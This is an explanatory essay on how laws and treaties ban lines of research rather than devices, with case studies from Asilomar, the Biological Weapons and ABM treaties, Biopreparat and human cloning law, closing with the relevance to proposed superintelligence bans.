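# Banning a line of research rather than a device, from human cloning to AI

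## What is the difference between banning a device and banning a line of research?

Most bans on technology are device bans, which forbid people to make, hold or use an object that the rule defines, such as a landmine or a nerve agent. A smaller group, research-direction bans, forbids work because of what it seeks or is likely to make possible, before a product exists. For example, many countries forbid scientists to clone a human being, which nobody has credibly done. The US government refuses to fund experiments that make certain pathogens more dangerous. Some people now propose to forbid research towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

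### The chain from aim to use

A technology usually comes into use in steps. Somebody has an aim and runs experiments to pursue it. The experiments yield knowledge, somebody uses the knowledge to build a device, and somebody uses the device. A ban can apply to any of these steps. The sequence is simplified, since real research returns to earlier steps and often yields knowledge that nobody was looking for.

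*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons, and existing treaties apply at several of these stages. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 applied at the last stage. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them, and countries went on developing chemical weapons between the wars, according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of past limits on science. The landmine and cluster munition treaties apply earlier, forbidding states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon but leaving the underlying technology open to all. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies earlier still, since it aims to keep the technology behind the bomb from spreading to more countries. Restrictions at any of these stages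 can also be partial. The think tank CNAS (2022) describes arms-limitation treaties, which permit a weapon but cap the number a country may have in peacetime.

Banning research rather than the use of its products gives a state more time to prevent harm, but it targets that harm less precisely. If a state forbids only the use of a weapon, the first violation may be the disaster itself. A ban on the experiment stops people who have harmed nobody and who may have wanted something else from the work. Much of biology is dual-use research, which the World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines as research for peaceful and beneficial ends whose products or findings someone could also misuse to do harm. Banning the experiments removes the benefits along with the potential for misuse.

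### Three tests for what counts as forbidden work

Anyone drafting a ban on a line of research has to define the forbidden work, and can do so in three ways. A purpose test depends on what the researcher is trying to achieve, a result test on what the work actually produces, and a risk test on what the work could foreseeably produce, whatever its purpose.

Suppose a fungus attacks wheat but not barley, and a law forbids anyone to make it able to infect barley. A team of botanists plans to give the fungus a gene from a related fungus that lives on barley. They expect the gene to slow its growth, and they hope to use the weakened strain as a kind of vaccine for wheat. Any specialist could tell them that the gene might also allow the fungus to infect barley. They insert the gene anyway, and the new strain grows slowly and does not infect barley.

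Under a purpose test the botanists have done nothing wrong, since they wanted to save wheat. Under a result test they are also in the clear, since the barley is healthy. Under a risk test they broke the law on the day they inserted the gene. Changing the facts a little changes the verdicts:

| What happens | Purpose test | Result test | Risk test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The botanists aim to protect wheat; specialists foresee a danger to barley; the strain spares barley | Lawful | Lawful | Forbidden |
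| The same, except that the strain infects barley | Lawful | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The botanists use a gene that no specialist would suspect; the strain infects barley anyway | Lawful | Forbidden | Lawful |
| A rival team tries to infect barley, with a gene that every specialist knows to be useless for it; the strain spares barley | Forbidden | Lawful | Lawful |

The third row corresponds to a real case in which researchers trying to control mice as pests accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent. The *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* gives this experiment as its example of an unanticipated finding. A purpose test would have allowed the work. A risk test would have allowed it too if no competent colleague could have foreseen the result, though that is hard to judge fairly once everyone knows the result.

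The tests also differ in when a regulator can apply them. A purpose test can be applied before the work starts, but it relies on what researchers write about their own aims, and a researcher can write down a different aim. A result test rests on the firmest evidence, but that evidence arrives only after the dangerous thing exists, so a regulator can punish and perhaps deter but cannot stop the first case. A risk test works in advance and does not depend on researchers' honesty, but somebody has to forecast the outcome of an experiment that nobody has done and decide how much risk is too much. If the threshold is low, the ban covers much ordinary work.

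A drafter can also combine the three tests. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) withholds federal money from research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Because of the "or", failing one test is enough. A barley law written this way would cover all four rows of the table. The policy has a second, milder category for work that "could potentially result" in one of the same outcomes, which can still get federal money after review by an independent body. Combining the tests therefore moves the hard judgment to whether work has a substantial risk of achieving an outcome or only a potential one.

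### Whom each instrument binds

The tests settle what is forbidden. A separate choice settles who has to obey and what they may still do.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it leaves lawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal ban | Everyone within the state's jurisdiction, whoever pays | Work outside the definition, and usually work abroad |
| Funding ban | People and institutions that take the government's money | The same work with other money |
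| Licence | Everyone who wants to do the work | The work itself, for holders who keep to the conditions |
| Moratorium | Whoever the underlying ban binds | The work, once a date passes or a stated condition is met |
| Publication control | People who hold the information | Often the research itself, but not its free circulation |
| Voluntary halt by scientists | Those who choose to join | Everything, as far as the law is concerned |

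A funding ban is easy to mistake for a criminal ban. The 2026 policy on pathogens has "stopping" in its title, but the U.S. Government acknowledges in the first footnote that it would need a further statute to stop all such research by American entities. It can only "strongly" encourage institutions that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and warn them that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for that money later. The policy does apply to some research that the government doesn't fund, because institutions that propose or carry out federally funded work of the milder kind must report each year on any dangerous or potentially dangerous experiments they run on other funds.

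A moratorium is a time limit that can be added to any of the other instruments. It may last longer than promised. In January 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily agreed to pause experiments on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread between mammals. They announced a 60-day pause, but according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, it lasted about a year.

Publication controls restrict the knowledge needed to build a device. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons even when the information came from outside the government. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. *Restricting Dangerous Research* gives three reasons why this was workable in the early Cold War. A single equation or schematic could save a rival years of experiment, censors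 could recognise the important figures, and a country with all the right figures still needed enriched material and large plants. Cryptography required no comparable materials or plants. The United States classed it as a munition in 1954 and made unapproved export a crime, but by the 1990s opponents were printing encryption algorithms on T-shirts, and in 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most limits on exporting retail and open-source encryption software.

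### Asilomar, a voluntary halt

The best-known voluntary halt concerned recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. At a scientific conference in 1973, some biologists raised the possibility that the technique could turn a harmless organism into an infectious one. This was a conjecture at that stage (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress). The biologists voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which appointed a panel. In July 1974 the panel published a letter calling on scientists to postpone certain experiments until somebody could assess the risk.

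In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether the pause should end. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and the decision to resume was not unanimous. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* replaced the pause with four levels of containment, and most experiments could go ahead at the level that matched their estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments required little more than lab coats and no eating at the bench. Low risk added a ban on pipetting by mouth. Moderate risk required gloves, negative air pressure and host organisms with a much reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory. At high risk, staff had to pass through air locks and shower on the way out, and the laboratory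 had to treat its waste and exhaust air. The participants put most faith in the biological barrier, meaning bacteria and DNA carriers unable to survive in nature.

The participants deferred three kinds of experiment altogether: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA able to make products harmful to people, animals or plants. None of these bans was permanent. The participants considered the experiments too dangerous "at this time", given the hosts and containment then available. They judged experiments by risk, regardless of the researcher's aim. They admitted that their first estimates of risk would be intuitive, but they defined the deferred experiments by features that a colleague could check at the bench: a class of organism, a type of gene and a volume of liquid.

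None of these restrictions had legal force. *Restricting Dangerous Research* reports that Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA experiments during the pause, at a time when their government had recently launched a secret biological weapons programme. In the United States, the restrictions became a condition of federal funding in June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, wrote them into guidelines for the scientists it supported. The guidelines added another temporary prohibition, on releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and most companies complied voluntarily. According to Johnson, members of Congress proposed going further, with bills ranging from a total moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories, but none reached the floor of either house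 in 1977 or 1978. The federal restrictions therefore remained a condition of funding.

NIH then loosened the limits quickly. By 1978 the first guidelines seemed needlessly strict and had no procedure for changing them; a revised version in December added one. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies. It lowered requirements again that November and exempted work with the strain from the guidelines in July 1981. The biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH money, with prior review for certain experiments. That June the committee also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA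 to develop biological weapons, because it judged that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered such use.

The Asilomar restrictions could end this way because they were based on risk, and people can learn more about a risk. Johnson reports that after a decade of experience, many thought the early estimates were exaggerated. But many opponents of cloning a person object to the aim itself, and a good safety record would not answer that objection.

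### Why the choice matters

Inspectors can verify a ban on a device by counting the devices and watching their owners destroy them, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does with chemical weapons. A ban on a line of research depends on the researchers' aims, which outsiders have to infer from grant applications, purchases, hiring and the choice of experiments, and the same evidence often fits an innocent project. Once researchers have told others how to do a successful experiment, no order can recall the knowledge. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even weapons treaties work best when outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not deeply integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. It argues that AI in general is likely to fail both conditions, but that efforts to build superintelligence are likely to meet them as long as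 nobody has succeeded. That would still require someone to identify which experiments belong to such an effort, which is the problem the three tests are meant to solve.

Knowledge can still fade if nobody practises it. *Technically Lost*, an essay on forgotten inventions, finds that humanity has lost very few technologies for good, but that there are many people could no longer make without starting again. By the late 1980s the United States had lost the knowledge needed to synthesise Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s. NASA kept the design documents for the engine of its Saturn V moon rocket but still had to re-engineer it almost entirely in 2013, because workers had built each engine by hand and hadn't recorded its quirks. Such skills can disappear in little more than a decade after production stops. A long research ban might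 therefore erode some of the practical skill behind a forbidden technology, but it would have much less effect on a published method that any competent laboratory can repeat.

### What scholars of restraint have collected

A small body of work examines how often people have held back from a technology. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, including weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet computer network. He warns that many need much more study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers only cases where somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead but concern about ethics or harm to others outweighed it. The research group has investigated three such cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect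 volunteers. It puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and attributes the restraint to scientists and environmental groups, whose opposition held up the experiments that would have to come first.

These collections are evidence that valuable technologies sometimes go unbuilt. They are weaker evidence about bans, because many of the projects ended over cost, doubts about feasibility or bureaucratic infighting, without any rule against them. They also mix different stages of development. Opponents of nuclear power mostly fought the building of plants, while opponents of geoengineering stopped experiments. The count could be too low, because projects dropped early leave few records, or too high, because some projects on the lists might never have worked.

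## How do device bans deal with the research behind the device?

Most device bans also forbid states to develop the device, so on paper they cover some research, but few define where development starts. Negotiators have usually left laboratory work alone and set the limit at a step that another country could see, such as a field test or an explosion. The Biological Weapons Convention instead sets the limit by the purpose of the work. It has no inspectors, and one of its violations was among the largest known of any arms treaty.

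### Mines and lasers: definition by design

The Mine Ban Treaty grew out of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for a treaty outlawing anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. Austria's delegation brought a first draft, according to a history by the United Nations (2010). The treaty text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This excludes charges that a soldier fires by command and mines built to be set off by vehicles. The treaty lets states keep a few mines for developing and teaching ways to find and clear them.

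A definition by design is a purpose test, because it depends on what the maker built the object to do. With a mine, an inspector can usually tell this from the trigger. The test works less well when somebody converts another munition into a mine, so Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to be set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The Act also requires only that the mine be capable of injuring somebody, whereas the treaty requires that it will.

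Lasers were harder to define, because armies already used them to measure distances and mark targets, and those beams can blind a person by accident. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations from inside the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for a ban. When Sweden and Switzerland first raised the matter in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. In 1994 Sweden proposed to forbid the use of lasers against people with the "intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight, which combined a purpose test with a risk test. The ICRC proposed to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the soldier intended or foresaw. Britain and the United States objected to a later draft because soldiers who accidentally blinded somebody with a range-finder might face war crimes charges.

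The protocol that states adopted in October 1995 covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether as "their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The second phrase settled a disagreement over the meaning of "specifically". The American delegates took the word to include weapons for which blinding was only one function. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American reading into the text. Nobody proposed a technical description of the weapon, which the ICRC thought would be extremely difficult to draft.

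The protocol does not cover blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. States need only take "all feasible precautions" to avoid it. Doswald-Beck points out that this exception is a problem in the case of binoculars, because a laser fired at them passes through and blinds the person using them, whereas a laser fired at an electronic sensor damages the sensor. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such blinding incidental, though the protocol does not settle the point.

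Whether the ban covered a laser could depend on how its maker described it, as two products from 1995 show. In a sales leaflet, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, a description that would have put it under the ban. An American rifle-mounted system could permanently blind people from up to a kilometre away, but it might have escaped the ban because its stated aim was to detect and jam optical devices. Human Rights Watch wanted all countries to stop developing tactical laser weapons because any of them might be used to blind, but negotiators did not go that far. The US Army nevertheless cancelled its system that October, and Norinco apparently withdrew its laser from sale, so nobody had to settle what the designers had intended.

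Ten states wanted the protocol on blinding laser weapons to ban production too. Four others objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. The protocol therefore bans only use and transfer, so its members may still develop and build blinding lasers.

### Germs and chemicals: definition by peaceful purpose

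The Biological Weapons Convention applies at a much earlier stage. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, which the security organisation NTI reproduces, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of kinds or in amounts that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

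Unlike a list of forbidden germs, the criterion covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or made, and it lets a vaccine manufacturer keep dangerous bacteria. It tests purpose, but it also refers to kinds and amounts, which would give inspectors something to measure if any existed. A laboratory that held far more of a pathogen than its vaccine work needed would have to explain the surplus.

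Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Scientists may study what makes a pathogen dangerous until they begin developing an agent with no peaceful justification, and the convention does not define that point. The boundary is harder to find because the convention allows agents for "protective" purposes. A government needs agents to test its vaccines and detectors, so the early experiments of a defensive programme can look the same as those of an offensive one. The convention also set up no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

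The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same criterion but adds a way to check it. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds kinds and amounts that fit that purpose. Governments must declare certain listed chemicals, and international inspectors visit the plants. But the inspectors see little laboratory research. A government need not declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Negotiators based this exemption on weight because it is easier to establish than a chemist's aims.

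### Missile defence: the laboratory door

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned that if either side built a national defence, the other would build more missiles to overcome it. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. Under Article V, each side undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Such systems could have given one country a nationwide defence before the other had time to respond.

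The ABM Treaty did not define "develop". *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a 1990 study, explains that the US government considered development to begin when a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working assembly of the parts) left the laboratory ready for field testing. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had given the Senate this reading in 1972. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* attributes it to the fact that neither country could verify what the other did "behind closed doors". Each country checked the other's compliance through what the treaty called national technical means, chiefly satellites, radars and signals intelligence. In its letter sending the treaty to the president, the Department of State (1972) noted that both sides had promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide things from them.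 A laser therefore counted as research while it was on a bench in a closed building, and as forbidden development once engineers mounted it on an aircraft and took it to a test range.

This kind of monitoring worked well for large objects. In 1983 the United States announced it had detected a big radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards, and this one did not. The Soviet Union offered to dismantle it in 1989. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* counts the radar as the only genuine and significant Soviet violation.

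Smaller technology was harder to monitor. A space laser able to destroy missiles would have needed a mirror at least four metres across, compared with 2.4 metres for the Hubble telescope, so the study suggested limiting mirrors in space to two or three metres. The performance of infrared sensors for tracking warheads depended largely on detectors and computers hidden inside the satellite, and their mirrors were about the same size as those used in astronomy. For these satellites, the study could suggest little more than exchanging data and holding consultations.

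### The dispute of 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a national missile shield that would include weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on "new physical concepts". *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) reports that the statement surprised even the secretary of state, George Shultz. Eight days later Shultz called the new interpretation "fully justified" but said the administration would keep to the old one.

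The argument was about Article II, which defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory" and then added that such systems were "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read the list as part of the definition, so a laser in space was not an ABM system and Article V did not cover it. On his reading, the only limit on such technology was Agreed Statement D, a supplementary clause that required the two sides to negotiate before deploying systems based on "other physical principles". Sofaer added that the traditional reading would make this clause redundant, because the treaty would already have banned deployment.

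Harbour rejects this for several reasons. The comma before "currently" makes the list a description of 1972 technology, and "currently" would serve no purpose if the list were complete. Agreed Statement D refers to future devices as "ABM systems". Redundancy proves little, since treaties often contain repetition. And from 1979 until McFarlane's announcement, the president's annual arms control reports used "ABM systems" to cover new technologies.

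The negotiating record is less clear, but the traditional reading has a much stronger case. President Nixon had instructed the American delegates to seek a ban on all mobile systems, including future ones, but not to reveal which new technologies the United States was studying. Soviet delegates asked how anyone could limit devices that nobody would specify. On 15 September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that Article V would cover "any type of present or future components". In December the American Raymond Garthoff proposed adding the word "currently" so that the definition would include later technology, and the Soviet side accepted it the next day. Harbour grants that the record contains the best evidence for Sofaer's reading, because Soviet delegates kept objecting to limits on future systems after Karpov's statement. But Harbour thinks they were objecting to limits on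 fixed land-based lasers, which the two sides had not yet settled. Every American negotiator rejected Sofaer's reading except Paul Nitze, who by 1985 worked for Reagan.

Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the ABM Treaty's limits, and Harbour finds that the Reagan administration never carried one out. According to *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, planners instead defended doubtful tests by arguing that the device was not a true component or that they were not testing it "in an ABM mode". One planned space laser, Zenith Star, was to fire at spacecraft in orbit rather than at missiles. Brent Scowcroft, later national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, suggested asking whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union doing the same test.

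Neither side in the legal dispute doubted that research was lawful, but the Soviet Union tried to get it banned. In March 1985 it sought a ban on "space-strike arms" that would have included research, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev asked only that all SDI work stay in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

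### Nuclear tests: the explosion

Nuclear test bans prohibit an even more visible step in weapons development. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where an explosion was easier to confuse with an earthquake. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on how many inspections each would accept to tell the two apart. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, and a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories monitors tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

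The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not stop weapons laboratories from doing other research. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992 and has since maintained its warheads with supercomputer simulations, laser experiments and "subcritical" tests, which involve no self-sustaining chain reaction. India refused to sign the treaty in 1996, partly because it considered it discriminatory to let the nuclear powers go on improving their weapons in laboratories. The objection has some force, because the United States can check its simulations against the more than a thousand tests it had carried out by 1992, and a country that has never tested has no comparable record.

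Even so, banning test explosions restricts research, because designers have less reason to trust a new, untested type of warhead. The restriction is weakest for simple designs. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first test-exploding one like it. Governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore also rely on secrecy laws and controls over materials.

### Biopreparat

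The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and created Biopreparat within about two years. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medicines, and it did produce some, but its institutes also secretly worked on biological weapons alongside Soviet military laboratories. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people at some 40 sites. That figure comes from a defector and probably includes many people who worked only on ordinary products, but historians agree that the Soviet programme was the largest of its kind.

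Vaccine work was a useful cover story for a weapons program under the Biological Weapons Convention. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the convention's general purpose criterion allows the vaccine. A satellite could photograph the buildings but could not show what the scientists inside intended.

The first major sign of the wider Soviet programme was an accident in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. The United States suspected a nearby army laboratory, which was not part of Biopreparat, but had no proof. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British officials visited four of its sites in January 1991, but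 their hosts kept them out of some areas and offered peaceful explanations for what they saw. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. The same year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it, though the US government has since accused Russia of continuing to work on biological weapons.

The convention failed because nobody had the means to check compliance, not because of its wording. Nobody could have argued that Biopreparat's weapons work had a peaceful justification, and Soviet officials never tried to; they denied that the work existed. About 14 years passed between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection.

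### Why negotiators stop at a visible step

A government that accepts a ban it cannot check may give up work that its rival continues. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme afterwards. A ban that applies only from the field test or the explosion onward carries less of this risk, because each side can watch the other with its own satellites and instruments.

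Governments could let inspectors into laboratories too, but they often have secrets there. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would put defence and commercial secrets at risk and still not catch a determined cheat. Earlier, American negotiators of the ABM Treaty had protected the testing of fixed land-based lasers because their government was secretly developing them.

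States also want to keep research going so that they can respond sooner if a rival breaks the treaty or finds a new technique. The same research makes it easier for them to leave the treaty. The United States had been free to do research and fixed land-based testing under the ABM Treaty for three decades when it withdrew in June 2002, and it began placing interceptors in Alaska about two years later.

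## How do human cloning bans define what is forbidden?

Some legislators who wanted to prevent human cloning made the researcher's aim the offence. Others, including Britain's, banned placing the cloned embryo in a woman, a physical act late in the process. Arms negotiators usually set the limit at a step that another country can see, but human cloning involved no weapon or test site, and other scientists wanted to use the early experiments for medicine.

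### One procedure, two uses

To clone a mammal by nuclear transfer, a scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. The nucleus holds nearly all of a cell's genes. An electric pulse or a chemical then makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it, and within about a week it becomes a hollow ball of a hundred or more cells. The scientist can then either break up the ball to grow stem cells, which match the donor's genes and can turn into any tissue, or put it into a womb in the hope of a birth. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and colleagues at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh used the second method to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs.

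Research cloning (for stem cells) and reproductive cloning (for a baby) are the same experiment until the embryo becomes a ball of cells. Legislators who object only to cloned babies want a rule that applies after that point, while those who object to destroying embryos want to stop the work at the egg. Almost everyone in these debates agreed on banning cloned babies, but disagreement over research cloning blocked several of the bans or left them unclear.

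### Banning the aim

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) was the first binding international ban. It prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". The ban depends on the intervention's purpose, so a failed cloning attempt violates it, but prescribing fertility drugs that happen to produce identical twins does not. Nineteen countries signed on the first day, Jeremy Laurance reported in *The Independent*. Britain did not, because it had not yet signed the parent convention on biomedicine.

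The protocol defines "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear gene set. A clone gets a few genes from the egg, in the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy, and the drafters wanted to prevent a cloner from arguing that the child was therefore not quite identical to the donor. The protocol doesn't define "human being". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) leaves that to each country's law. If a country counts an embryo as a human being, the protocol forbids its scientists to make a cloned embryo for any purpose. The Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean only a person who has been born, which leaves research cloning outside the protocol. This gap is limited, because a state must join the parent convention before it can join the protocol, and the convention separately forbids creating human embryos for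 research.

At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban research cloning as well. In November 2003, a motion to postpone the debate for two years passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN's page on the *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*. Diplomats then gave up on a treaty and negotiated a nonbinding declaration. The General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

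The UN declaration calls on states to ban every form of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This condemns all cloning if "inasmuch as" means "because", but if it means "to the extent that", each government can decide which cloning is incompatible with dignity and permit the rest. Britain still voted against the declaration because it did not explicitly allow research cloning. BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported that countries that permitted such research said they would carry on as before.

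The same disagreement is why the United States has no federal statute against cloning a person. The House of Representatives voted to ban both kinds of cloning in July 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in February 2003, by 241 to 155. The Senate passed neither bill, because too many senators wanted to protect stem-cell research. In 2007 the House rejected, by 213 to 204, a narrower bill that would have banned only putting a cloned embryo into a womb. Many members voted no because the bill would have left research cloning legal.

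American law does restrict cloning, though. Since 1996 Congress has refused to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, and its definition covers embryos made by cloning "or any other means". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said since 1998 that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, which it would not give while the procedure was unsafe. Some states have their own bans, starting with California in 1997. A privately funded scientist in a state without a ban may therefore clone embryos for research.

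### The British definition of an embryo

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Parliament also tried to rule out cloning with a clause that forbade the HFEA to license anyone to replace the nucleus of "a cell of an embryo", which was how people in 1990 expected cloning to work. The team that made Dolly put the nucleus into an egg, so strictly speaking the clause did not apply, as BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning* points out.

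The Act's definition of an embryo had the same weakness. It referred to "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. The government knew about the problem, but its lawyers had advised in 1997 that a court would consider the Act's purpose, which was to regulate embryos, and read it as covering cloned ones.

The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged that reading in court to force Parliament to reopen the law, not to leave cloning unregulated. Mr Justice Crane agreed with the party on 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. He read the words literally and held that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act. After the ruling, anyone in Britain could legally clone a human embryo without a licence and put it into a woman.

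Ministers legislated without waiting for their appeal. An Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, had been telling journalists about plans to clone a baby, and on 25 November an American company announced that it had cloned human embryos. According to the Department of Health's notes on the new law, ministers introduced a bill on 21 November, the House of Lords took it through all its main stages on the 26th, the Commons did the same on the 29th, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

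The single operative sentence of the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman's body a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The word "cloning" appears only in the title. According to Hansard for 26 November 2001, Lord Hunt, the health minister, said that such terms "mean different things to different people" in a fast-moving science. To decide whether the ban covered an embryo, a court would need to establish only how it was made.

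Parliament wanted to prevent cloned babies, but a prosecutor had to prove only where the embryo came from and that the defendant put it in a woman, not that anyone intended to produce a baby. A researcher who wants only stem cells has no reason to put an embryo in a woman, so that step distinguishes reproductive cloning from stem cell research better than a lab notebook could.

The 2001 Act's ban did not match cloning exactly. A doctor can also make genetically identical people by splitting a fertilised embryo in two. The Council of Europe's protocol forbids this, but the Act did not, and Lord Hunt relied on the HFEA to refuse licences for it. The Act did forbid implanting an embryo grown from an unfertilised egg by parthenogenesis, even though such an embryo need not be genetically identical to anyone.

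In the Lords, Baroness Knight objected that under the bill scientists could still create cloned embryos, implant them in animals, grow them in artificial wombs if anyone invented one, or export them to clinics abroad. She also doubted whether the law would count an embryo made from a human cell and a cow's egg as human. Lord Hunt agreed that the bill was not comprehensive, but he did not want it to be, because the government meant to keep research cloning legal under licence.

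The higher courts closed most of these gaps by restoring the older law. On 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal on 13 March 2003. Emily Jackson, a lawyer and HFEA member, explains the judges' reasoning in BioNews' *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*. In 1990 nobody had thought that an embryo could exist without fertilisation, so Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made in other ways. The judges therefore read the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" as specifying when regulation began, not how an embryo had to be made.

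The BioNews article *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* objected that the clause on replacing nuclei showed Parliament had known about cloning and wanted it banned. This is a fair point about Parliament's intention. The judges read one part of the Act according to its purpose and the other literally, and both readings favoured licensed research. In 2004 the HFEA gave scientists in Newcastle the country's first licence to clone human embryos for stem cells.

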